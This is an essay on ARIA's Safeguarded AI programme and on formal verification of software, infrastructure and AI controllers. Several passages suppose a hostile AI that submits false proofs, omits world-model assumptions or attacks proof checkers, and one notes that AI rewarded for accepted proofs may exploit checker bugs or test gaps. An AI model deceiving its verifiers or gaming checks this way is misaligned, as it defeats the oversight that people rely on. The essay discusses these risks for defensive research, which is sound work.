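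Dalrymple and colleagues allow weaker guarantees where a complete proof is out of reach, such as a risk estimate that becomes more accurate as the verifier does more computation. Ammann, who now directs ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, proposes other refinements. The specification can compare the risk of harm with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, since some valleys would flood anyway. A monitor can check whether incoming observations still fit the world model, and a simpler backup controller can take over if they don't. The proof can cover the main controller, monitor and backup as one system.

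### How an untrusted AI can supply the proof

In the reservoir example, the verifier could do the arithmetic itself. A realistic system has so many possible proofs that the verifier needs help finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can make the search manageable by dividing a proof into parts, as good programmers do when they explain to themselves why their code works. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof has about 1.1 trillion candidates, but splitting it into two separate 20-step proofs reduces the total to about 2 million.

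An AI can also supply a certificate, which is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. For the two-gate plan, a certificate could assign a number *V* to every situation. Let *V* be *k*/1,000,000 when the valley is dry and *k* hours of the year remain, and let *V* be 1 after a flood. The verifier has to confirm three facts:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
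- In every model, *V* does not rise on average from one hour to the next.

The last of these holds because each hour that passes lowers *V* by one millionth, while the chance of a flood, at most one in a million, raises its average by at most the same amount. The probability of a flood is therefore at most the starting value of *V*, 0.00876. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with 0.876 pence, never borrows and never gets favourable odds has at most a 0.876 per cent chance of ever holding a pound.

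Mathematicians call such a *V* a supermartingale, and ARIA is funding a project at the University of Birmingham on certificates of this type. When a neural network controls a complicated physical system, people may be unable to write a suitable *V* by hand, so Ammann suggests training a second neural network as the certificate. The AI then handles the difficult task of finding the certificate, and the checker can stay small.

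An AI that wanted the valley to flood could submit a false certificate, but a sound checker would reject it, so the attempt would only waste time. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals, also from Ammann's programme, states the principle as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

That is true of searching for proofs but not of everything an AI might do in the process. A hostile AI that helped to write the world model could leave out the shared power supply. Ammann recognises that as AI takes over the proofs, people have to place more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. Her programme is developing tools to help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. She also says it is an open question how far the benefits depend on the AI being aligned and reliable. A hostile AI could also target the proof checker, since a bug there could let a false proof through. In SoTA Letters'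 *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she names proof checkers among the software that most needs verifying.

### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

David "davidad" Dalrymple outlined an early version of the plan in a 2022 forum post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The name comes from Eric Drexler's idea of an "open agency", in which AI systems with separate, limited roles share a large task, so that nobody has to give all of it to a single agent with its own goals. In Dalrymple's version, people and AIs would write a formal model of the world together, and people would agree on which outcomes were acceptable. AI would then look for a plan and a proof that the plan stayed within the agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped this would help end the acute risk period.

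He was able to try part of it when he became director of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million and published its original thesis in early 2024. The programme's original aim was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of persuading others to deploy powerful AI only under the control of a gatekeeper.

The work had three parts. In the first, theorists would design the languages for world models, specifications and certificates, and engineers would turn them into usable tools. In the second, a specialised machine-learning team would train AI to use the tools. ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million for this, according to Ammann's programme. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. In the third, other researchers would try the gatekeeper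 on practical problems, and ARIA had suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible uses. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams had joined this part, with Oxford leading two of the projects.

The theoretical part is the most ambitious. A power station involves software that runs in discrete steps, machinery that changes continuously, random faults and sometimes neural networks. Engineers describe each of these in a different mathematical language, and the theorists want a single language that can describe them together. Ammann compares this goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the databases that most organisations now use. ARIA has backed 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures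 fit together.

### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before choosing a team. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He had designed the programme assuming that a dedicated team would have to teach AI to write models and proofs. By late 2025 he thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of these abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every application. He mentioned this to colleagues shortly before the deadline, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop.

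The £18 million went to the toolkit, which now had a wider purpose. ARIA had first meant it mainly for AI that controls physical systems, but Dalrymple wanted it to also cover verifying software and hardware, groups of AI agents whose work people could audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. The engineers are also redesigning the underlying software for use by AI. They imagine a database that can require a proof before it accepts a change, with many AI agents exploring different lines of proof at once.

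Dalrymple chose a formally verified firewall as the leading test case for the toolkit. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent messages between sites over dedicated wires. Many of these connections now use the internet, where an attacker anywhere can try to reach them. A verified firewall would protect the connection between two sites. Ammann says operators should be able to add such components to existing systems. Replacing a water company's control equipment would take far longer than placing a new device in front of it.

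The specification might require that only messages from the authorised site get through, and that no message, however malformed, can crash the firewall or take control of it. This would protect old equipment with many unknown flaws from outsiders on the internet. But if an attacker took over a computer in the operator's own control room, the firewall would correctly accept a harmful command sent from there.

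Dalrymple preferred information technology because AI might change society sooner than he had thought, so the programme needed results sooner, and researchers learn much faster from software than from physical infrastructure. He also expected AI to carry out longer research projects by itself, which people would need better tools to oversee.

ARIA plans to release the toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on it. He points out that a model can pass a set of tests by exploiting gaps in them, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Better models would make the tools more useful. Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars suggests a drawback, since companies would be training models to reason better in general, not only to defend better. Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "win-win", but that depends on the defensive benefits arriving before the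 dangerous abilities.

In 2026 the programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems. The gatekeeper was supposed to offer a safer way of using powerful AI than an open-ended chat service. This made most sense if developers kept the most dangerous models off the open market, but Ammann's programme concluded that they had not. A gatekeeper does little good if attackers can get a comparable model without one. ARIA had also lost confidence that countries would soon agree to require gatekeepers.

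The existing projects on physical systems will continue until they finish, and Ammann wants to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. For now, the programme mainly protects computers, including those attached to infrastructure, and has postponed most proofs about how the infrastructure itself behaves.

### Where the programme stands in late 2026

Dalrymple has become a technical adviser and Ammann has succeeded him as director. ARIA's chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, an American military research programme that built verified software for vehicles. *Safeguarded AI* is due to finish at the end of 2027.

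Its eight cybersecurity projects are the main test of the new strategy. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the call for proposals, teams of typically two to four people work in eight-week cycles, with an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent "red team" that has been able to watch them work then spends a week trying to break it. In the final week, the builders study the attacks and choose their next target.

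This is a sensible design because a red team can find what a proof leaves out, such as an attack that nobody included in the specification. The short cycles also let the builders choose harder targets as AI improves. But a week is a short time for each attempt, and a component that survives has been tested against only that team.

The call set a start date of 1 September 2026. Teams that began then should have finished one cycle by late October and could complete about seven more before funding ends in November 2027. In early December, ARIA's account of the projects still covered their aims but not their results. Builders can still apply, and ARIA expects to fund a few more teams.

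The older parts of the programme have produced more preparatory work than actual protection. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least seven of the theory projects had closed by September 2026. The theorists aim to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. ARIA has good reason to fund such work, but the work will not make a water company more secure until someone builds on it.

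### From proofs to time for coordination

Supporters hope that verified components will leave attackers with fewer systems to exploit, which would close off routes to large-scale harm. They hope people will then have more time and more trust in one another to agree on how to handle advanced AI.

Ammann argues for the first part of this chain only for "pure cyber", her term for attacks that consist solely of sending data to a machine. Such an attacker has to find an input that makes the code behave in a way its designers didn't intend. If a proof rules out all such behaviour, no such input exists. She concludes that attackers' present advantage comes from how people build software and is not a permanent feature of computing. The argument is convincing where a complete specification exists, but according to her call for proposals, the only specification for many processors is hundreds of pages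 of ambiguous prose.

Pure cyber excludes fraudsters who trick employees, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and leaks through physical effects. The call estimates that pure cyber causes 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Stopping all pure cyber attacks would therefore leave more than half of the damage, and some attackers would switch to the methods that still worked. Ammann replies that defenders could then concentrate on fewer problems, and that each successful attack would cost attackers more.

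Whether hardening systems leads to fewer catastrophes depends on which systems people choose. Verifying one operating system, browser or compiler can protect the thousands of systems that rely on it, while verifying a thousand obscure programs might achieve little. Ammann still expects the effort to be very large. In SoTA Letters she compares it with the work on the year 2000 problem, when thousands of teams prevented a disaster by repairing software in advance so that it could handle the new date. The comparison fits the scale of the work but makes success seem more likely than it is, because those programmers knew their deadline, as Ammann acknowledges, and had no adversary looking for the places they missed.

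The link to coordination is the least developed. Ammann points out that a proof's usefulness depends on how many parties are willing to act on it. A regulator who can check a company's proof that a system is safe need not take the company's word for it, provided the regulator can also confirm that the proof applies to the system in use. Cryptographic methods might let the company demonstrate this without revealing its secrets. Rival governments could use similar techniques to check each other's promises about AI, but they would first have to agree on what to promise. A firewall at a power station would help them reach an agreement mainly by giving them more time to negotiate, since it does not show one government what another is training.

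## How far can software be made secure by proof?

ARIA's strategy assumes proofs keep attackers out of real software. The longest test of that assumption is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers in Sydney proved correct in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware directly and keeps programs from interfering with one another, so one flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers kept it small by moving jobs such as running disks and network cards out to ordinary programs.

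### seL4 and HACMS

The 2009 seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the team verified 7,500 of the C lines. The proof was 200,000 lines long, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Linux, by comparison, has more than 30 million lines of code.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how the proof works. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do in response to every request, then proved that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. If *B* stands for the set of possible behaviours, they proved

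*B*(C code) ⊆ *B*(specification).

This relation, called refinement, makes later proofs easier. If no behaviour allowed by the specification lets a program overwrite another program's data without permission, no behaviour of the C code does either. The team therefore proved this property about the specification, which is much simpler than the C code, in only 7.4 person-months.

Proving that a kernel meets its specification does not by itself prove that it keeps data secret. Suppose the specification lets the kernel answer some request with either 0 or 1. A kernel that answered 1 whenever another program's secret key began with a 1 would still meet the specification, but it would leak part of the key. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing such choices from the specification and repairing the proofs, and another 20.4 proving that programs could not learn each other's data. Two researchers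 also checked the compiled kernel against the C code, so that nobody had to trust the compiler.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of the 20.5 went into general tools, and the team estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need only six person-years of proof. Changes also take a lot of proof work. One set of new features altered 12 per cent of the existing design code and added another 37 per cent, and the team needed up to two person-years to prove the kernel correct again. The verified kernel is still reasonably fast, passing a short message in 227 processor cycles, against 188 for the team's fastest unverified version.

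Testing and use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification revealed another 144. Many were simple typing mistakes, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code since 2009, despite hundreds of tests for every change and more than a decade of use in products. The project is reporting on itself, but it also reports its failures. Over the same period, people found defects in every part of the kernel that the proofs leave out, including the startup code and the assumptions about the hardware, and in unverified versions of seL4, such as the multicore version. The same engineers wrote the verified and unverified code, so their skill alone does not explain the difference.

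A deliberate attack tests software more severely than ordinary use does. DARPA, the American military's research agency, arranged such attacks in its HACMS programme. In the best-known trial, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter, the Little Bird, around seL4. The attackers started with control of a Linux system on one of the helicopter's computers, as if they had already broken in. They had six weeks and far more access than real attackers could expect, but they failed to get out of the Linux system or disrupt the flight.

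The engineers had verified the software that isolated Linux from the rest of the helicopter's systems, but not Linux itself, which presumably had as many flaws as ever. This matters for hardening because a few thousand lines of verified code can limit the damage from millions of lines that nobody will verify soon. The trial is weaker evidence of how the helicopter would fare against a superintelligence, or even against the models of 2026, because the attackers were one team of people working for six weeks.

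### Where the bugs in verified systems lie

In a study published in 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the programs to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

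A study of compilers supports the same conclusion. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and the CompCert compiler comes with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. The proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In the study, researchers generated random C programs and checked whether compilers translated them correctly. In a passage quoted on seL4's website, they reported that they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in its central stages of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested.

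The tools are a smaller target, but a flaw in them can affect every program that relies on them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, by feeding it large numbers of odd inputs. This uncovered a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need, so the proof about zlib was still valid, but the program as a whole was open to attack.

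Lean's proof checker has also had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that a successful check is still important evidence, but that readers should run further tests before relying on it if an AI wrote the Lean code. This caution is sensible because an AI trained to get proofs accepted is rewarded for exploiting any bug in the checker, whereas a human mathematician would usually report it. Running the same proof through a second, independently written checker removes much of the risk.

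A hardware fault can make a correct program fail even when the proof and the tools contain no mistakes. The proof that `sum` never reads outside its buffer assumes that memory returns whatever number the program stored there. Suppose *i* is 3 and the program has just checked that it is less than *n*. If the bit worth 1,024 now flips, *i* becomes 1,027 and the program reads far outside the buffer. Cosmic rays occasionally cause such flips, and attackers can cause them deliberately with Rowhammer, a method in which a program reads some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits change in the rows next to them. In 2015 Google researchers used it to take control of a Linux kernel. Error-correcting memory makes such attacks harder but does not rule them out.

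Nearly all of these bugs lay outside what had been proved. Proof therefore works as its supporters say, and an attacker who faces verified software will look for flaws in the specification, the surrounding unverified code and the hardware.

### What AI has done to the cost

Little software has been formally verified, mainly because of the cost. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, May 2026) still described verification as too expensive for most production use. AI has been changing this so quickly that results from 2025 are mainly useful as a starting point.

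In a November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark reported success rates for "vericoding", in which a person supplies a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. The rates were 82 per cent in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many proof steps, while Lean leaves more of the proof to its user.

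The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), and they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 per cent of the tasks. Solutions were typically under 100 lines. When the researchers inspected a sample of the successes, about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language.

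In early 2026, AI was much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. Anthropic had used a group of AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. In February, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) said AI could not yet prove the compiler correct.

By August the tests had grown from single functions to whole projects. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) assembled 43 projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, covering areas such as cryptographic protocols and blockchains. An agent had to write all the code for a project and prove every specification. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. Most failures were on properties that involve several parts of a project at once. Agents needed to build up a shared set of intermediate results, as a human team would, but they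 tended to work on each specification separately.

Two months later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, reported that they had verified an entire operating system kernel with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The kernel, xv6, is one that MIT wrote for teaching. It is close to seL4 in size, which allows a rough comparison:

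| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 1.6 million, including some user programs |
| Human effort on the proof | 20.5 person-years | Two researchers, 102 days |
| Designed to be verified | Yes | No |
| Several processor cores at once | Not verified | Verified |
| Secrecy between programs | Proved later | Not proved |

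If both MIT researchers had worked on this full time, they would have spent a little over half a person-year, about a twentieth of the 11 person-years that the Sydney team spent on seL4's own models and proofs, excluding its general tools. This comparison somewhat overstates how much effort AI saved, because the MIT researchers are leading experts who could use tools that did not exist in 2009, and the estimate leaves out the cost of running the AI. They also designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. But they proved things that the seL4 team had to assume, such as the correctness of the code that starts the machine.

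Their main theorem limits what the system can print. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can reply only with `hello world` or one of a list of error messages. For this to be true, the kernel must handle eight processor cores, interruptions at any instant and sudden power cuts without a mistake that could affect the output. The theorem doesn't require the system to print anything, so it would also be true of a machine that never did. The researchers therefore ran the system and saw that it printed.

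They found 11 bugs in xv6, although it had existed for years. They also found one in the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and one in a tool that translates the model into Lean. A valid proof could have been misleading if it relied on a faulty model, so it is encouraging that trying to write the proof exposed the fault.

In the largest project so far, Claude proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes this work with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing widely used code. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs are about 900 times as long as seL4's original proof.

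According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted each fuzzing test into a theorem that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure, which Claude then had to prove. There are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> such inputs, so fuzzing could not cover them all. A typical compiled program had 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof. When a proof failed because of a bug in the library, Claude could fix the bug, and it prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

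Other teams have used AI to verify software that attackers care about. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the Signal messaging app, down to the machine instructions. Tegmark had said in his talk a year earlier that his group was working on verifying Signal. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine of the type browsers use to turn web page code into machine instructions as it runs. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote the engine and all the proofs in four weeks. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used agents to write and verify security software, including parts of the protocols that protect web traffic. He estimates that supervising them took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification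 by hand.

For small, well-defined systems, AI supervised by experts has cut the human effort by a factor of perhaps 20 or more. Whole operating systems are still a long way off. At xv6's ratio of about 240 lines of proof to each line of code, Linux would need more than seven billion lines of proof, about 40 times what Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. At the pace of 2026, the obstacle looks more like money and computing power than a limit in principle, provided somebody can specify what Linux is supposed to do.

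### Specifications become the bottleneck

Fast AI-generated proofs are of little use if they prove the wrong thing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens by reproducing another team's method for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 and a standard set of 164 short programming tasks. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of those, 94.7 per cent had no formal statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a separate specification.

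The method gave Dafny examples of correct answers, which Dafny assumed rather than proved. Dafny did prove other things, such as that the programs eventually stop. The programs may still have been correct, but "99.1 per cent verified" did not mean that 99.1 per cent had been proved correct.

Vempaty and colleagues then tried their own system, which uses AI to write the specifications as well as the programs and rejects any program whose guarantee does not refer to a specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the verified programs still failed tests that the AI had not seen. In their example of how this can happen, a function is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, the function can return 0 and still meet the specification.

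Proving software secure still requires people. In Jason Hickey's project, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, nobody reviewed the proofs, and people focused on the statements and designs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue more generally that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and about which model. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the evidence supports their claim. Philipp's verifier also accepted some defective code, and he needed tests, trials with other software and human review to find the defects.

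Security is easier to specify than correctness in general, because some security properties are the same for every program. A specification can require that a library never write outside its own memory, whatever the library is for. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 per cent of the serious vulnerabilities in major products to memory-handling errors, so proving software against a single generic specification could remove a large share of the problem. Because the specification is generic, Anthropic could verify 123 libraries without first describing what each one does. A proof can rule out other vulnerabilities, such as showing one customer another customer's bill, only if somebody has specified who may see which data.

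### Cheaper attacks and old machines

The same progress has helped attackers. Mussington (2026) writes in *The Harness Gap* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities on its own, including one that had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. In a test on Firefox, it produced working attacks 181 times, compared with two for the previous model. Mussington argues that restricting Mythos would not remove the danger, because attackers could do most of the same work by combining freely available models.

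On 21 October the PHP project issued fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, though SC Media UK reported no mass attacks by then. Although defenders had found the flaws first, owners of sites running PHP still had to install the fixes before attackers broke in.

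Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that finding bugs with AI gives defenders no lasting advantage, because the same AI is just as useful to attackers. She writes that verified software could let defenders "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely". She cites seL4 and HACMS as early successes that were too laborious to repeat widely, and expects AI to remove that obstacle.

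The claim about bug-finding is somewhat too strong. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and the defender's AI and the attacker's AI each find 90 per cent of them independently. The defender fixes 180, and the attacker finds 18 of the remaining 20, which is more than enough for an attack. But if both sides use the same model in the same way, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who goes first may leave the attacker with almost none. Developers can create this advantage by giving defenders early access to a new model. It lasts until a better model appears, when defenders have to start again.

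A proof still holds when a better model appears, because the attack it rules out stays impossible. Ammann is right to that extent, and seL4's record supports her. But failed proofs also reveal bugs, so in the short run verification gives attackers another way to find them. Verification favours defenders only once they have finished the proof and installed the verified software.

The claim is weakest on installation. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt at least a third of the NHS trusts in England, because many computers still did not have the fix. A verified replacement for Windows would not have protected those hospitals either if nobody had installed it. The manufacturers of many older devices have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business, so the owners have no new fixes to install.

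The newest methods partly answer this objection. Anthropic's project verified existing libraries, so users can keep their software and install a repaired version of the library that behaves the same way. However, its proofs concern code compiled for RISC-V processors, and most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering everything that a complete x86 Linux program does as it runs. Working directly on compiled programs also lets one method cover many languages and compilers, which should make old software easier to deal with. For equipment that nobody can update, the remaining option is to put something verified in front of it, like ARIA's proposed firewall.

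Proof could therefore make particular components secure while attacks on the rest of the internet continue for many years. During that time, attackers will have better AI to use against the old machines still in service.

### When the mathematics gives way

Firewalls and messaging apps depend on cryptography, and here even the theorem at the centre of a proof is conditional. It usually assumes that some mathematical problem *P* is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. By an argument called a reduction, cryptographers show that anyone who could break the system could use the same method to solve *P* with little extra work. It follows that

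if *P* is hard, the system is secure.

Nobody has proved that any of the mathematical problems used in cryptography is hard to solve. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them. Proving software secure was supposed to remove the need for this kind of evidence.

A correct proof doesn't make encryption secure if the problem it relies on turns out to be easy. This happened to SIKE, a candidate for the American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Its designers had proved that breaking it would require solving a certain problem about elliptic curves. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a way to solve that problem and broke a version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core.

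On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected. Both companies still decided to switch to those standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

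Without the names of the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell which security proofs, if any, depend on a broken one. But the announcement does illustrate the risk that a verified program will exactly carry out an algorithm that no longer protects anything. If a firewall accepts only messages with a valid digital signature and an attacker learns to forge signatures, the firewall will let the attacker in and still meet its specification. The failure could also affect many systems on the same day, since most of the internet relies on a handful of algorithms, while bugs in ordinary software usually vary more from system to system.

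Wei Dai, a cryptographer who wrote the widely used Crypto++ library, had earlier used the experience of provable cryptography to warn people working on AI safety against relying too heavily on security proofs. Cryptography is a fair test of such proofs because its problems are purely mathematical and specialists have spent decades on its definitions. If assumptions fail even there, they are at least as likely to fail in a proof about a hospital network.

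This failure is easier to repair than most, however, because the reduction makes its assumption explicit. Once a problem turns out to be easy, engineers know which systems to change. They can also combine two algorithms so that an attacker has to break both, as Signal and others have done to prepare for quantum computers. The proofs about the surrounding code mostly still hold after the change. But proof cannot show in advance which assumption will fail, and AI is now searching for the weak ones faster than people ever did.

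## Can a proof protect a power grid?

A verified firewall can stop strangers from sending commands to a power station, but the grid also has to survive failed cables, broken generators and attackers who get in some other way. To prove that it will, engineers need a world model that covers machinery, weather and customers. Software proofs also rely on a model, but it describes a processor whose designers specified what each instruction does. National grids have grown piece by piece over a century, and their behaviour changes by the hour.

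In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops the software-testing tool Hypothesis, separates four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He considers the gaps between them a serious problem for every formal method. For a grid, the property people want is that the lights stay on. The specification might be that the frequency never falls below 49.5 hertz (Hz) after a sudden loss of supply up to a given size. The implementation is the control program, and reality includes faults that nobody thought to model.

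### What happens when a power station fails

In most of the world, grids carry alternating current at 50 Hz, and the large generators spin in step with it. If a power station suddenly disconnects, customers keep drawing the same power. The remaining generators supply the missing energy from their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, protection systems disconnect more generators to prevent damage, and the grid can collapse.

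The speed of the fall follows from how much energy the generators store. Rotational energy is proportional to the square of the speed. If the machines hold energy *E* at the normal frequency *f*₀, a small fall of Δ*f* releases about 2*E*Δ*f*/*f*₀. A shortfall of Δ*P* drains energy at the rate Δ*P*, so

rate of fall ≈ *f*₀ · Δ*P* / (2*E*).

If a grid with *f*₀ = 50 Hz and *E* = 140 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) loses 1.4 GW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, its frequency falls by 50 × 1.4 / 280 = 0.25 Hz every second. Without a response, it reaches the 49.5 Hz limit in two seconds, too soon for a person to intervene.

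A simple rule for 1.4 GW of batteries can limit the fall in frequency. The batteries take half a second to react, then raise their output steadily over the next second until it matches the missing power. The shortfall averages half its original size during the ramp, so over the whole response the frequency falls as far as it would in one second at the full rate. With Δ*P* in gigawatts and *E* in gigawatt-seconds, the total fall is 25Δ*P*/*E* Hz. This gives a small theorem: for every loss up to 1.4 GW and every *E* of at least 70 GW·s, the frequency stays at or above 49.5 Hz.

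| Loss | Stored energy | Fall per second at first | Limit reached without a response | With the battery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 GW | 140 GW·s | 0.25 Hz | After 2 seconds | Fall stops at 49.75 Hz |
| 1.4 GW | 70 GW·s | 0.5 Hz | After 1 second | Fall stops at 49.5 Hz |
| 2.8 GW | 140 GW·s | 0.5 Hz | After 1 second | Passes 49.5 Hz after about 1.1 seconds |

The operator only needs to know that *E* is at least 70, not its exact value. Many motors draw slightly less power as the frequency drops, which slows the fall. The model leaves this out, which makes it pessimistic, as a sound overapproximation requires.

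In the 2.8 GW case, the batteries have no more power to add, and the frequency keeps falling. The theorem is still true because it only covers losses up to 1.4 GW, so it gives no assurance against an attacker who disconnects 2.8 GW.

### Attackers choose the worst case

Grid operators usually prepare for accidents. Two large power stations rarely fail in the same second by chance, so an operator might reasonably keep enough reserve power to replace one, but an attacker would try to make both fail together.

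Steve Omohundro addressed this difference in the discussion below *Provably Safe AI*. He thinks ordinary probability is good enough for uncertainties that an adversary cannot influence, but an adversary may control things that look random. For example, mechanical engineers can reliably model how steel beams bend, but tampering with the beams' manufacture can make those models wrong. He concludes that formal models must include ways their own assumptions could fail.

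The attacker might be able to attack a grid without touching a power station, by switching on many home car chargers at once. A typical charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so 400,000 of them would add 2.8 GW of demand, with the same effect on frequency as losing 2.8 GW of supply. A world model that listed only power station failures would omit this attack. The attacker could also wait for an hour when wind and solar supply most of the power and few heavy generators are spinning, so that *E* is low.

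Accidents can exceed the assumptions too. On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid lost about 1.9 GW of generation after a lightning strike, but its operator held reserves for a loss of only 1 GW. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic relays stopped the fall by cutting off about a million customers. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power. Investigators for Europe's grid operators traced the collapse to excessive voltage, which made generators disconnect one after another. The frequency formula does not include voltage, so a grid could meet every condition of the battery theorem until moments before such a collapse.

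Defenders can get a stronger guarantee by installing more batteries. With 2.8 GW of batteries and the same rule, the frequency would stop falling at exactly 49.5 Hz after the 2.8 GW loss in the example. Quinn Dougherty suggests in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* that the prospect of a superintelligence could justify spending far more on protecting grids than lesser threats would. But somebody would still have to choose the largest attack to prepare for, because a proof can't determine that.

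### A simple controller behind a clever one

If an AI controls the grid, engineers can back it up with a simple, trusted controller instead of proving that the AI itself is safe. They call this design simplex. The AI stays in control only while the simple controller could still return the system to a safe state.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann describes a version called black-box simplex, in which the advanced controller can be as opaque as a neural network. A monitor checks that the system remains recoverable, meaning that the simple controller could take over and keep it within its limits. If the monitor predicts that two more steps under the advanced controller would make the system unrecoverable, it hands control to the simple one at the next step.

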